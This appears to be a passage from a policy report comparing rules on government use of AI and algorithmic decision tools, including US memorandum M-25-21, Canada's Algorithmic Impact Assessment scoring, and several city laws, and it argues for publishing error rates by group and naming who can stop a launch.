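The White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. If an AI system is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment before using it. The assessment covers the quality of the data and possible effects on civil rights. Agencies must stop using systems that don't meet the minimum standards, though a senior official can grant a waiver.

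An earlier memorandum, M-24-10, had also required agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it. The 2025 version dropped that explicit requirement, and it doesn't apply to cities, even when they run programs with federal money.

Some state and local rules are stricter. A Connecticut law passed in 2023 requires state agencies to assess an AI system before they introduce it, and forbids them to introduce it if the agency's head determines that it will cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. However, the agency's head may be the person who most wants the system.

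In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing unless the city council approves it after finding, among other things, that it will not perpetuate bias. The ban covers the crime maps that the EU rules leave out, and the police cannot approve their own tool. New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 only requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they have used, so the public learns about that use after it has happened. Spitler's *Fighting Pre-Crime* recommends San Jose's AI principles, which apply to all city departments, including the police. Principles are easier to adopt than a required test, but departments can also more easily claim to meet them without changing what they do.

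### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. The requirement includes systems that use fixed rules as well as those that use machine learning, so it can cover a computerized point score. It doesn't apply to cities, but they could copy it.

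The assessment is an online questionnaire that gives points for risk, for example if a decision is hard to reverse or affects vulnerable people. It gives separate points for mitigation, such as consulting experts or having a process to test data for bias. The result is:

impact score = risk points ÷ maximum risk points

If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool reduces this score by 15%. The score then places the system in one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale. Higher levels have stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement, and a system at the highest level needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

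The reduction can move a system near a boundary to a lower level. A system that scores 55% is at level III, where a person must make the final decision. With enough mitigation points, its score falls to about 47%, which is level II, where the system can decide by itself. But many of those points are given for having a process, whatever the process finds. Canada's rules separately require departments to test their data for bias before launch, but they don't set a maximum gap in error rates between groups or require an independent count of the people missing from the data.

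### How the rules compare

| Rule | Covers simple point scores | Requires results by group | Asks about people missing from the data | Can stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI, from December 2027 | Not hand-written ones; unclear for simple statistical scores | From providers, "when appropriate" | Partly, through rules on data quality | Yes, but providers of benefits systems check themselves |
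| EU bans, in force | Same as above | No | No | Yes |
| US disparate impact in housing | Yes | No, but a lawsuit usually depends on them | No | Sometimes, through a court |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not hand-written ones | Not explicitly | Partly, through data quality | Yes, for federal agencies |
| Connecticut's law | Only if they count as AI | Not explicitly | No | Yes, if the agency's head finds discrimination |
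| Canada's assessment | Yes, if automated | No fixed measure | Partly, through bias testing | Yes, at the highest level |
| Amsterdam's register entry | Yes | No | No | No |

None of these rules requires a city to count the people its records miss. A city could comply with every rule that applies to it and still not learn that a building had lost heat if nobody called.

### Delay and paperwork

Testing takes time, and people who need help can be harmed while they wait. If rent relief works for the people at highest risk, each month that Allegheny County kept its queue instead of switching to the best models would leave about 17 more of them without help. The county could get most of the benefit sooner by sorting tenants in a spreadsheet, which probably wouldn't require an AI assessment. But the spreadsheet would also overlook people losing a home for the first time, and no AI rule would require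 the county to check for this.

There is little evidence that such duties deter useful tools. The European Union justified its delay partly by finding that compliance was more burdensome than expected. That finding supports having standards and authorities ready before the duties begin, but it doesn't show that cities abandoned systems that would have helped people. The stronger objection is that AI rules don't apply to the old procedure, so a city that finds the software requirements too onerous can keep using an untested human process.

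There is better evidence that assessments can become a formality. Smart Check went through the data protection and human rights assessments, an AI impact assessment, and a security review, and was still used on real applicants. New York's hiring law and Sweden's fraud score also show how easily organizations can skip an audit or ignore its findings.

Amsterdam found the problem by comparing errors between groups on real applications, and an official then had the authority to stop the project. A law could require both the comparison and this authority without much paperwork. The city would have to publish a table of errors by group for the new system and the one it replaces, publish an estimate of who is missing from the records, and name the person who can stop the launch.
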